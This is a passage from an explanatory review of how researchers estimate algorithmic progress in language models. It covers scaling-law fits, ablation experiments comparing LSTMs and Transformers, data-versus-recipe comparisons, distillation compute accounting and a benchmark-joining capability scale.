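Ho and colleagues had noticed the discrepancy and offered another explanation. Two well-known scaling laws differ on how fast loss falls with compute. In the older one, published by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI in 2020, loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.048. In the Chinchilla law of 2022, the exponent is about −0.3. The two curves have similar slopes between about 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP but very different slopes outside that range. Most models in the study lie in or near the range, so the data can hardly distinguish the two laws. The study's own exponent, about −1/20, is close to the older law's.

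This explanation is plausible, partly because Kaplan and colleagues also got their small exponent from controlled training runs, so a small exponent does not by itself indicate selection bias. The missing E may also contribute. If part of the loss is irreducible, the total loss falls by a smaller percentage than the reducible part, and a formula without E will find a weaker effect of data. Ho and colleagues doubt that this matters, because adding E left the exponents almost unchanged. But the fitted E for the larger version of WikiText was zero, so adding it could not have changed much for that dataset.

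Whitfill calls the ninefold figure very much a first pass and accepts that the two values of β could differ for many reasons. The size and direction of the remaining error are unknown. The published intervals do not include this error, because resampling the same models measures how much the estimate depends on chance but cannot measure the effect of skill that no one recorded. Whitfill thinks the problem affects almost every attempt to infer algorithmic progress from models that developers chose to build.

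One remedy would be to find something that changed how much compute laboratories used without affecting the quality of their methods, such as an unexpected chip shortage. The other is to run experiments in which researchers set the compute and the algorithm themselves. Ho and Whitfill published an essay calling for such experiments in November 2025. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page summarises the essay as saying that the existing data and assumptions are "shakier than most people realize".

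## Retraining old language models: gains that depend on scale

Experiments avoid the problem of hidden skill because one team chooses the algorithm, the data and the compute for every run. In a study first posted in November 2025 and since revised, Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments to find out which inventions could account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated from published results.

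They mainly compare two designs, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the Transformer. An LSTM processes text one word fragment at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. LSTMs were the usual choice for language models until the Transformer appeared in 2017. A Transformer keeps all the earlier fragments of a passage available and learns which ones matter for predicting the next.

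### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues began their ablation experiments with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, about 1/50,000 the size of GPT-3. They replaced one component at a time with an older version, adjusting the learning rate for each change. They compared how much compute each model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached.

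| Change | What the component does | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Post-RMSNorm to pre-RMSNorm | Rescales signals inside the network | 1.87× |
| SGD to AdamW | Updates the parameters during training | 1.67× |
| Sinusoidal to rotary encoding | Represents the order of the words | 1.44× |
| GeLU to SwiGLU | Transforms signals within each layer | 1.17× |
| Pre-layernorm to pre-RMSNorm | Rescales signals inside the network | 1.09× |
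| Choice among three learning-rate schedules | Sets how fast the parameters change | under 1.05× |

No single change doubled efficiency. The standard assumption about algorithmic progress is that gains from separate changes multiply. If one technique doubles training efficiency and another triples it, the two together should make training six times as efficient.

To test this, the team built a "Retro" Transformer, close to the 2017 original, by reverting four components at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but the measured gain was only 1.33×. For the whole path from an LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplying the gains gives 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×.

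Gundlach and colleagues suspect that the parts of a modern model work well together, so an old part hurts performance more there than in the model it came from. If so, removing parts one at a time would exaggerate the value of each. Some techniques also help one design more than another. For instance, the AdamW family of optimizers improves Transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used a different optimizer.

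The size of the shortfall depends on how one estimates the gains from the training runs. The 1.33× and 7.9× come from curves fitted across models of several sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7× and 5.9×. By that measure, multiplication overstates the value of the four components by about 30%, compared with a factor of 2.7 using the fitted curves. The gains fall short of multiplying either way, but the experiments do not show clearly by how much.

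Overlap between improvements matters when estimating progress from a list of inventions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei as writing that leading companies often find improvements of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. Ten independent improvements of 1.2× would multiply to 6.2×, but the total would be smaller if they overlapped as these components did.

Gundlach and colleagues took estimates of other gains from published work. They put the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word fragment, at about 2×. Better ways of splitting text into fragments may be worth 1.68× and better data up to 3×, though they consider both figures highly uncertain. Multiplying all the gains together gives about 80× at small scale, which is less than 1% of the supposed 22,000-fold gain.

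### Curves with different slopes

A gain measured on tiny models might be larger on big ones. To find out, the team trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, their estimate of the error that would remain in a perfect model, and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute:

L − 1.9 = a × C^(−α)

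The exponent α measures how fast the loss falls as compute grows. If two designs have the same exponent, their lines are parallel on a logarithmic graph and the gain is the same at every scale. If the Transformer's exponent α_T is larger than the LSTM's exponent α_L, the lines diverge. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute-equivalent gain of a Transformer trained with compute C:

f(C) = constant × C^(α_T/α_L − 1)

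The lines did diverge, with an LSTM needing 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. At 2017 compute levels, the gain estimated from the fitted curves is about 77×. Gundlach and colleagues call this slightly larger than earlier estimates and cite 60× from Ho and colleagues, but the conference version of the Ho study gives 9.6×.

By contrast, the lines for the modern and Retro Transformers were almost parallel, as were the lines for two methods of updating the parameters. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum (2026)* supports the second result, finding large-scale exponents between 0.029 and 0.030 for all of the several update methods it compares. Improvements of this kind seem to shift the line without changing its slope.

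Earlier evidence on whether a network's design affects the slope was mixed. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers also had steeper curves than LSTMs in speech modelling, but other teams had reported little difference between designs. One possible reason for the Transformer's advantage is that it makes better use of long passages, as *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents (2026)* notes, citing Kaplan and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the advantage because they trained on passages of only 128 tokens (word fragments).

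The other gain that grew with scale came from correcting a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. With ten times the compute, a developer following their rule would train a model about 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla rule of 2022, both would be about 3.2 times as large. Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 rule to small test models, a failure to count some parameters, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

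Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain instead of measuring it. They assumed the Chinchilla law was correct, used it to predict how well a model with Kaplan proportions would perform, and worked out how much compute Chinchilla proportions would save. The two rules give similar results at the scale Kaplan and colleagues tested and diverge at larger scales, but the gain stays below 10× over much of the range developers now use. The calculation also assumes that developers followed the Kaplan rule before 2022, and for many models people outside the companies don't know what developers followed.

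### Extending the curves to 2023

Compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, reaching around 10^22 FLOP in 2023. The team could use that trend to convert a gain that depends on compute into a gain by a given date. Shares here are fractions of the logarithm of the total.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer with Kaplan proportions | 352× | 72% |
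| Kaplan to Chinchilla proportions | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the smaller components | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two changes whose value depends on scale therefore account for 88% of the log gain. Much of the progress that looked like steady invention may have come from one 2017 invention that became more valuable as models grew.

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000×. Better text splitting and better data, which the team left out of this sum, could account for a factor of up to 5. But the comparison is inexact, because Gundlach and colleagues treat 22,000× as the gain from 2012 to 2023, whereas Ho and colleagues calculated it for the nine years from 2014. At the same halving time, the gain over eleven years would be about 200,000×, or about 60 times the total.

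A perfect match would have been suspicious because, as Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out, the study omits techniques that made it practical to train on long passages, and these should also account for some of the gain.

Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings as gains of 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× a year at the frontier. Over eleven years those rates compound to roughly 90× and 24,000×, so the frontier rate corresponds to the full gain that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain. They can now explain a gain of 3,360×, or 2.1× a year.

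### Five orders of magnitude beyond the data

The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, by the 6 × N × D rule. The 2023 figure extends the fitted curves almost five orders of magnitude beyond that. Over that range, a small error in an exponent has a large effect. If the Transformer's exponent is 0.094, as in the first version of the study, changing the LSTM's from 0.070 to 0.073 would cut the extrapolated gain by almost half. When the team varied the fitted exponents, the gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×.

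The study's first version estimated a total gain of 6,930× by 2023 and 21,400× by 2025, with the two scale-dependent changes accounting for 89% and 91% of the log gain. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues published for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference still gives 6,930×. The latest version halves that figure because the estimated gain from replacing LSTMs fell from 725× to 352×. The largest LSTM had 11.2 million parameters in the first version and 20.5 million in the latest, which may explain part of the change. Both LSTM estimates are extrapolations, because nobody has trained LSTMs at the scale of 2023 for this purpose.

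The share attributed to scale-dependent changes barely moved, from 89% to 88%. This stability offers limited reassurance, because halving a total of several thousand reduces its logarithm by less than a tenth, so the share would have stayed near 88% even after a large correction. The rise from 7.9× to 29× is the strongest evidence because it lies within the range of the experiments.

That measurement depends on a fair choice of LSTM. The team copied good practice from 2017 and improved on it in places. For example, they switched off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. This lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. A single-layer LSTM also beat a two-layer one at the smallest and largest sizes they tested. But researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings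 for large LSTMs might narrow the gap or even change its slope. Similarly, researchers long thought SGD, an older method of updating parameters, was far worse than Adam for Transformers, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap.

The experiments did not test training data or post-training. By one estimate, reasoning training, which became important after the period the study covers, may improve a model as much as using ten times the pre-training compute would. Nobody has measured how that gain changes with scale. *Forethought's Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from a research organisation, argues that it probably grows, because reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one, and small models often fail to. The essay also cites a paper which found that data filtering, by contrast, helped at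 low compute but did harm once compute was large enough.

### A rate of 63% and a rate of zero

Better experiments could reduce all these errors, but they would not settle the rate of algorithmic progress. When gains depend on scale, the rate changes with the reference algorithm, the older method used for comparison.

Suppose a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using 4.1 times as much compute as the year before. Extending their curves, Gundlach and colleagues find that its gain over an LSTM would rise by about 63% a year, while its gain over a dense Transformer, which uses its whole network for every word fragment, would stay at 2×. The starting gain of 100× in this table is arbitrary.

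| Year | Training compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100× | 2× |
| 1 | 4.1 | 163× | 2× |
| 2 | 17 | 266× | 2× |
| 3 | 69 | 433× | 2× |
| 5 | 1,159 | 1,151× | 2× |

Algorithmic progress over those five years was 63% a year measured against the LSTM and zero measured against the Transformer, although nobody invented anything in that time. Both figures correctly describe the same models. An LSTM's loss falls slowly as compute grows, so matching each improvement in the Transformer's loss takes a huge amount of extra LSTM compute.

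The choice of reference matters only because gains depend on scale. If every gain were the same at all scales, replacing one old method with another would multiply every gain in the column by the same number and leave the growth rate unchanged, just as a price index grows at the same rate in dollars and in cents. When gains depend on scale, that number changes as compute grows, and the two growth rates differ by the rate at which it changes. More data would make each growth rate more precise but could not single out one of them as the rate of progress. A rate of algorithmic progress therefore needs to specify both the reference algorithm and the path that compute is expected to follow.

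A forecaster can still get a consistent answer by sticking to one reference throughout. In the earlier invented example, the gap is seven orders of magnitude and compute grows 3× a year, so if nobody invents anything more, the system arrives in 14.7 years. The forecaster could instead measure effective compute in LSTM units. A gain that grows 63% when compute grows 4.1-fold is roughly proportional to C^0.35, so effective compute in these units is proportional to C^1.35. The gap becomes about 9.4 orders of magnitude, but effective compute grows by 0.64 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.48, so the system again arrives in 14.7 years.

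The error comes from mixing the two. A forecaster who states the requirement in terms of today's methods but takes the growth rate from a comparison with LSTMs will divide 7 by 0.64 and get 10.9 years. The mistake is easy to make because historical studies measure progress against old methods, while forecasters ask what it would take to build a system now.

The zero in the example may be wrong. Forethought cites two papers in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at only 10^20 FLOP. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* reports other changes to Transformers whose advantage grows with scale, including one that enlarges the network during training. If these results hold, the gain over a dense Transformer would rise each year too, without any new invention. The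 scale-dependent share would also be higher than 88%, because Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture of experts as a fixed 2× gain.

Researchers have kept using a single rate, partly because the alternative requires data that hardly exist. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that better methods might make the line relating capability to compute steeper as well as shifting it. Measuring this would require frontier models trained at very different scales, so the paper leaves the question open. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) also gives developers with small and large budgets the same yearly rate, even though its team includes four members of the Gundlach study. Its main theorem does not depend on this assumption, since it holds for any two exponential growth rates. The theorem shows that scores with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions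 answered correctly, eventually converge. But if the largest developers gain more from each invention, convergence will take longer.

### If compute stops growing

The study's reconstructed gain of 2.1× a year includes the effect of growing compute. Using figures from the study's first version, Forethought calculates that if developers had never trained with more than 10^18 FLOP, the gain from 2017 to 2025 would have been 155× instead of 21,400×, and the halving time about 13 months instead of 7.

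Even the 13-month figure comes almost entirely from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. The mixture-of-experts and component gains come to 2.6× from 2017 to 2023, or 1.17× a year, a halving time of more than four years. Byrnes allows for some techniques the study left out and guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm, other than the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, add up to less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. Neither figure includes gains from better data.

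One reading of these results is that large gains really are available only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme case. They replace the usual formula, A × T (algorithms times training compute), with

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Improving the algorithms tenfold, to A = 1,000, changes nothing, because there is too little compute to use them. Raising T to 100 increases capability to 10,000. In this model, once algorithms have outrun the available compute, further discoveries are worthless until compute catches up.

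On this reading, a halt in compute growth would also halt most algorithmic progress. It would also hinder discovery, because researchers could not recognise methods that help only at scales they cannot reach. In the first version of the study, the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM was about 6× at 10^15 FLOP but more than 100× at 10^23. With compute frozen in the invented example, algorithmic progress of 2.83× a year would close the gap in 15.5 years. At 1.3× a year it would take about 61 years, and at 1.17× about a century. Data and post-training would presumably shorten the last two times, but nobody knows by how much.

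The other reading is that researchers found methods suited to large scale because compute was growing, which economists call directed technical change. A company that expects ten times as much compute in a couple of years has little reason to look for the best way to use today's amount. It also can't check methods that need far more compute than it will have. If so, the scale dependence reflects where researchers chose to search as well as what there was to find. Cunningham and colleagues think the study shows conclusively that the simple A × T model is wrong, but they consider this a possible explanation of its results.

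On this reading, progress would slow at first if compute stopped growing, because methods under development for larger models would lose their value. Researchers would then try to make better use of a fixed amount of compute, as university groups already do to some extent, and progress could recover. AI systems improving their own methods on fixed hardware could also look for improvements that work on that hardware. Past rates of progress don't show how fast progress would be under these conditions, because the leading companies have never had to work with fixed compute for long.

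Some evidence suggests that progress toward a fixed, modest target can be fast when people aim for it. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.6× a year, far above the 1.17× from the component gains. The two figures are not directly comparable, because training time also falls when programmers use their chips more efficiently, which does not change the number of FLOP used. Compute was also growing over those years, so some of the methods may have come from work on much larger models.

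Which reading is right matters for policy as well as forecasts. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and restrict algorithmic research, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If most gains depend on growing compute, the cap alone would hold back capabilities for longer, and the case for restricting research would be weaker. If researchers can redirect their efforts to small training runs, the cap would gradually lose its effect.

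Forethought adds a reason why past rates may be a poor guide under either reading. Each new level of compute may let researchers find a different set of useful methods, and the number available at one level is little help in predicting the number at the next. If compute stopped growing at 10^32 FLOP, researchers could still have many methods to find that would have been useless, or impossible to test, at 10^27.

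## Better data or better algorithms: the 2019 to 2025 comparison

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same kind of web text, so their experiments could not show how much progress came from better text. Loss is a poor way to compare datasets, because a model trained on encyclopaedia articles will predict other encyclopaedia articles well and forum posts badly, and neither loss shows how useful the model is. If much of what people call algorithmic progress is better data, a forecaster who treats it as a series of inventions may be projecting the wrong trend.

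### Crossing recipes with datasets

Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment to separate the effects of better data from those of better algorithms, which they describe in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published model recipe and one public dataset. A recipe covers everything except the text, including the network's design, the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The first dataset is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last is UltraFineWeb, whose makers filtered scrapes of the whole internet using a classifier trained to predict which text improves a model.

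Patel and Han used training budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. At each budget, they looked for the best balance between model size and amount of text. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions, and used the scores to estimate the compute-equivalent gain of each newer dataset and recipe over its 2019 counterpart.

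| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Gain at 10^19 FLOP | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both together | about 15× | 1.57× |

The 15× follows from the yearly factor that Patel and Han report for the joint change. They say that data produced 3.24 times as much gain as recipes, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. On the logarithmic scale that forecasts use, data contributed 1.9 times as much as recipes, or about two-thirds of the sum of the two.

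Patel and Han also conclude that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent. They fitted a formula in which each model's score is an average plus one effect for its recipe and one for its dataset. This formula explained 88% of the variation among the 49 combinations. The rest is a mix of interaction and noise, which can't be separated because they trained each combination in this grid only once.

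The savings in compute look less independent. If they multiplied, the newest recipe on the newest data would have been 44 times as efficient as the 2019 pair, but the measured figure is 15. A formula that fits 49 scores fairly well on average can still be wrong about that one combination, and adding points on a test is not the same as multiplying savings in compute. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined improvements to the Transformer. Whatever the cause, multiplying the two headline numbers overstates total progress about threefold.

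### Small models and easy questions

The largest runs used less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, and Patel and Han warn that the data gain may shrink in larger models. Junk text harms a small model more than a large one because the small model has less room to store what it learns. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger, less filtered collection. The problem is worse at the frontier, where developers train some models on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends so that they can use smaller models, which are cheaper to run.

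The estimated recipe gain may be too low. Many recipe changes keep a large run from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Small runs don't have these problems, so the changes save no compute there. Some other gains grow with scale, as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. Patel and Han think the main value of work on recipes may have been to make large amounts of compute usable.

Some evidence from larger models supports each side. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests a single change to the network, called Canon layers, in a model with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. That is about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly 5,000 times Patel and Han's largest budget. The changed model matched the ordinary one's final score on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge and problem solving, with about 30% fewer tokens, a gain of 1.4×. A gain of that size from one change at that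 scale suggests that recipe gains do not fade as models grow, though it can't show whether they increase.

Gundlach and colleagues cite *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which compared datasets at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. Most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, so a 12-fold gain looks high. But Li and colleagues claimed a tenfold gain for their new dataset. If both findings are right, careful data selection still helps at a thousand times Patel and Han's scale, and much of the gain came late instead of accumulating at a steady 1.51× a year.

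The 12× figure also depends on the test. The Pile is newer than OpenWebText but did much worse in the experiment. Its 22 sources include patents, legal opinions, computer code and medical papers, which probably help little with general multiple-choice questions. A programming test might have ranked the datasets differently.

Patel and Han's joint rate of 1.57× a year is well below the 3× that Ho and colleagues found. As possible reasons, they mention scale, the choice of test, and their omission of improvements in tokenizers, the programs that split text into fragments. Ho and colleagues measured perplexity on fixed pieces of text, and Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that better training data matters much less for perplexity than for benchmarks. It would therefore be a mistake to combine the two studies and say that data accounts for two-thirds of the 3×.

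### Three terms instead of two

The AI researcher Beren Millidge had proposed a similar experiment a year earlier. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) argued that forecasters should split AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, instead of calling all progress that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic". Millidge's main example was Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba that performed far better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, despite having almost the same design and training setup. Millidge attributed nearly all of the difference to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions close to what benchmarks test.

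Millidge compared this to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century. A child coached for an exam from birth will beat an equally gifted child who has never seen one, but Llama 2 might still know more than a newer model about obscure forum posts from 2008. On this view, part of the measured progress comes from training data that more closely matches the tests. This helps when the tests resemble useful work, but forecasters can't assume the same gain on tasks that nobody has prepared data for.

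Millidge was judging from experience and admitted to having no detailed evidence. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho mostly agrees, because the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, do not look different enough to explain the efficiency gain that Ho's own estimate implies. At the estimated 10× a year, training methods would have become a million times as efficient in the nearly six years between the two models. But Ho is not fully convinced that data explains the rest of the gain, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

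Byrnes divides the term further, into five kinds of change.

| Kind of change | Example | Byrnes's guess at its size |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Better optimizers | Under 10× since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction |
| Handling long passages | Attention methods that need less memory | Important, but not quantified |
| Fitting the software to the hardware | Faster code for the same calculation | Perhaps 20× over a careless first version, with a ceiling |
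| Data | Expert-written text, synthetic text, filtering | Not quantified in general |
| New kinds of training and use | Learning from human feedback, reasoning, tools | Hard to express as efficiency |

Chips can't run at more than 100% of their capacity, so using them more fully can't keep delivering tenfold gains. This limit matters because a forecast compounds its growth rate every year. According to figures a reader posted in reply, large training runs from 2019 to 2025 used between 30% and 55% of their chips' capacity, with no clear upward trend. Much of the engineering only kept larger clusters from becoming less efficient.

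Byrnes tried the breakdown on nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it cost $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold drop in seven years. Byrnes roughly split the drop into 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from better use of hardware, 5× from the learning algorithm and 8× from data. These factors are guesses chosen to multiply to 600, but as in Patel and Han, data is the largest once hardware is set aside.

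Outsiders often cannot tell whether a gain came from better data or better methods. Gopher, a family of models that DeepMind described in 2021, matched two open model families from 2023 on a common-sense test while using roughly a tenth of the compute. One reader took this as evidence of better methods, but Byrnes replied that Gopher's training text contained about 20 times as many books. Either explanation could be right, and nobody outside DeepMind has the training runs needed to decide between them.

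### A small model and the large model behind it

Some data gains come from compute that the usual accounts leave out. In distillation, developers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". In the original method, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The term now also covers training on text the teacher has written, a form of synthetic data. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, lists three uses of compute: training the teacher, running it to produce the material, and training the student. People normally count only the student's training, which makes the student look extremely efficient.

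DistilBERT is the standard historical example. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) trained a student model with 40% fewer parameters than BERT, Google's language model from the year before. The student scored 77.0 on a set of nine language tests, 97% of BERT's 79.5. Epoch AI puts the student's training compute at 3% of BERT's, from which Ho's essay derives a thirty- to fortyfold saving.

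The 3% figure seems to come from confusing BERT with RoBERTa, a later version trained on much more text. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on 8 graphics chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours. They do not give BERT's training compute, but they compare DistilBERT with RoBERTa, which took 1,024 chips for a day, or 24,576 chip-hours. The ratio is 2.9%. Because RoBERTa was trained on much more text than BERT, the saving relative to BERT was probably far smaller.

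Even if the 3% were right, the gain would depend on how many students share the teacher's training compute. Suppose training the teacher takes 100 units of compute and training each student takes 3, ignoring the compute needed to run the teacher. If n students share one teacher, each student's total is 3 + 100/n, and the gain over training a BERT from scratch is 100 / (3 + 100/n).

| Students sharing the teacher | Cost of each | Gain |
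|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 0.97× |
| 10 | 13 | 7.7× |
| 100 | 4 | 25× |
| Teacher not counted | 3 | 33× |

Sanh and colleagues also built the student's starting network by copying every other layer of its teacher, BERT. When they started from random values instead, the student's score fell by 3.7 points, more than the gap between DistilBERT and BERT.

Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, measured part of the missing energy use in current models, using a 32-billion-parameter teacher. Ordinary fine-tuning of a 1-billion-parameter student used 7.0 kilowatt-hours. Two kinds of distillation used about 16.8, because running the teacher took so much energy, and improved the student's quality score only from 0.69 to 0.70 or 0.71. For larger students, ordinary fine-tuning used less energy and gave better results. These totals still leave out the teacher's original training.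 Lambert and Luccioni expect distillation to do better when many students reuse the teacher's output. *Distillation Scaling Laws* similarly concludes that distillation is worthwhile when a teacher already exists or will serve many students, but generally not when a developer has to train a teacher for a single student.

Some claims are much larger. Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), at Lenovo, say that creating a distilled model with 8 billion parameters is over 2,000 times as compute-efficient as training its ordinary counterpart. Comparing a short run on 4 billion tokens of teacher output with ordinary pre-training on 8 trillion tokens would give a ratio of about that size, if the comparison left out the compute used for the teacher and for the student's earlier training.

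The savings also vary with the test. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 kept 95% of R1's score on a mathematics test but only 69% on a test of graduate-level science. The essay's weak guess is that distillation reduces compute several-fold when the distilled model has to keep a broad range of abilities.

A company that can already use someone else's model is right to leave out the compute used to train the teacher model, since the company doesn't pay for that training. Leaving it out is wrong in a forecast of when AI will first reach a new level, because no stronger teacher exists yet. Multiplying a gain that came from large teachers by the growth in the largest training runs also counts the same compute twice.

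### Filtering as know-how

The data gain is still real, and much of it is knowledge in the ordinary sense. Most of the datasets in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Their makers improved on earlier datasets largely by learning what to extract and throw away. Someone in 2019 who knew how to build UltraFineWeb's classifier could have made a much better dataset from that year's web.

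Readers of Byrnes's essay made a similar objection about synthetic data. AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself, and few people would credit its success to better data, since the algorithm produced the data. Mathematics problems with checkable answers became far more valuable once developers knew how to use them to train models by reinforcement learning. When a method and its data are useless without each other, there is no correct way to divide the credit between them.

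A forecast depends more on what sustains the gain than on what people call it. Filtering draws on a finite stock of text, so better filters can add little once the best text has been found. In the running invented example, the gap is seven orders of magnitude and training compute grows 3× a year. At Patel and Han's joint rate of 1.57× a year, the gap closes in 10.4 years. If the data gains stopped today and recipes kept improving at 1.24× a year, it would take 12.3 years. With compute frozen, it would take 36 years with the data gains and 75 years without them.

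Developers can also buy data, which makes progress depend more on budgets than on discoveries. In 2025 Beren Millidge put the revenue of two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each, most of it apparently from large AI developers. This money paid for doctors and scientists to write questions and worked answers, and for engineers to build copies of websites for models to practise on. Millidge thought the spending might be growing three- or fourfold a year, but didn't have enough data to be confident. Such growth can outpace the discovery of ideas for a while, then slow abruptly when budgets do. The buyer also keeps the data to itself, whereas a published idea soon helps everyone.

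Millidge moved towards somewhat longer timelines because of this, reasoning that a system which needs experts to cover every skill still lacks the general ability to learn. Synthetic data might remove the limit, but Patel and Han did not test this and call it a crucial open question. They also report an argument from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that suggests faster progress. Much past work on datasets consisted of training models on different selections of text and keeping the selection that did best. Automated researchers could do this work early, so data gains might speed up even if the supply of new ideas did not.

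## Frontier models since 2023: hidden compute and changing tests

Patel and Han trained all of their models themselves, so they knew how much compute each had used. Outsiders have to guess this for the strongest models released since 2023, because the leading companies rarely publish a model's size or the amount of text it was trained on. Tests also stop distinguishing the best models within a few years or even months, so a researcher who needs a long series of scores has to combine results from different tests, given to different models at different times.

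Post-training has made both problems worse. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. On a graph of capability against compute, that looks like a large jump in efficiency, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much came from better pre-training. Companies publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to estimate a trend. In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho found one figure for yearly progress in post-training, an estimate of 3× in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic calls the estimate informal and gives no reasoning for it.

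### Joining 38 tests into one scale

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind tackled the problem of worn-out tests in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took some of the tests that each of them took. The team collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests and fitted a formula to them:

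score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ keeps scores between 0 and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The team set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, to zero. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year.

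A single number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities. Several Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming test and worse on one that uses images. The team also checked whether developers had tuned their models to well-known tests. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on tests whose results developers advertise than on other tests. This difference equals less than three months of progress and could be due to chance.

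To get from capability to efficiency, the team used a second formula:

C = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The team estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within one family, all built with the same methods. This largely separates the effect of compute from that of methods, even though both improved over the same years. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta and with four models each, and their average k was 0.168. Among frontier models that the team did not classify as distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

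The result changes a lot with the family used to estimate k.

| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2× to 10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7× to 50×) |

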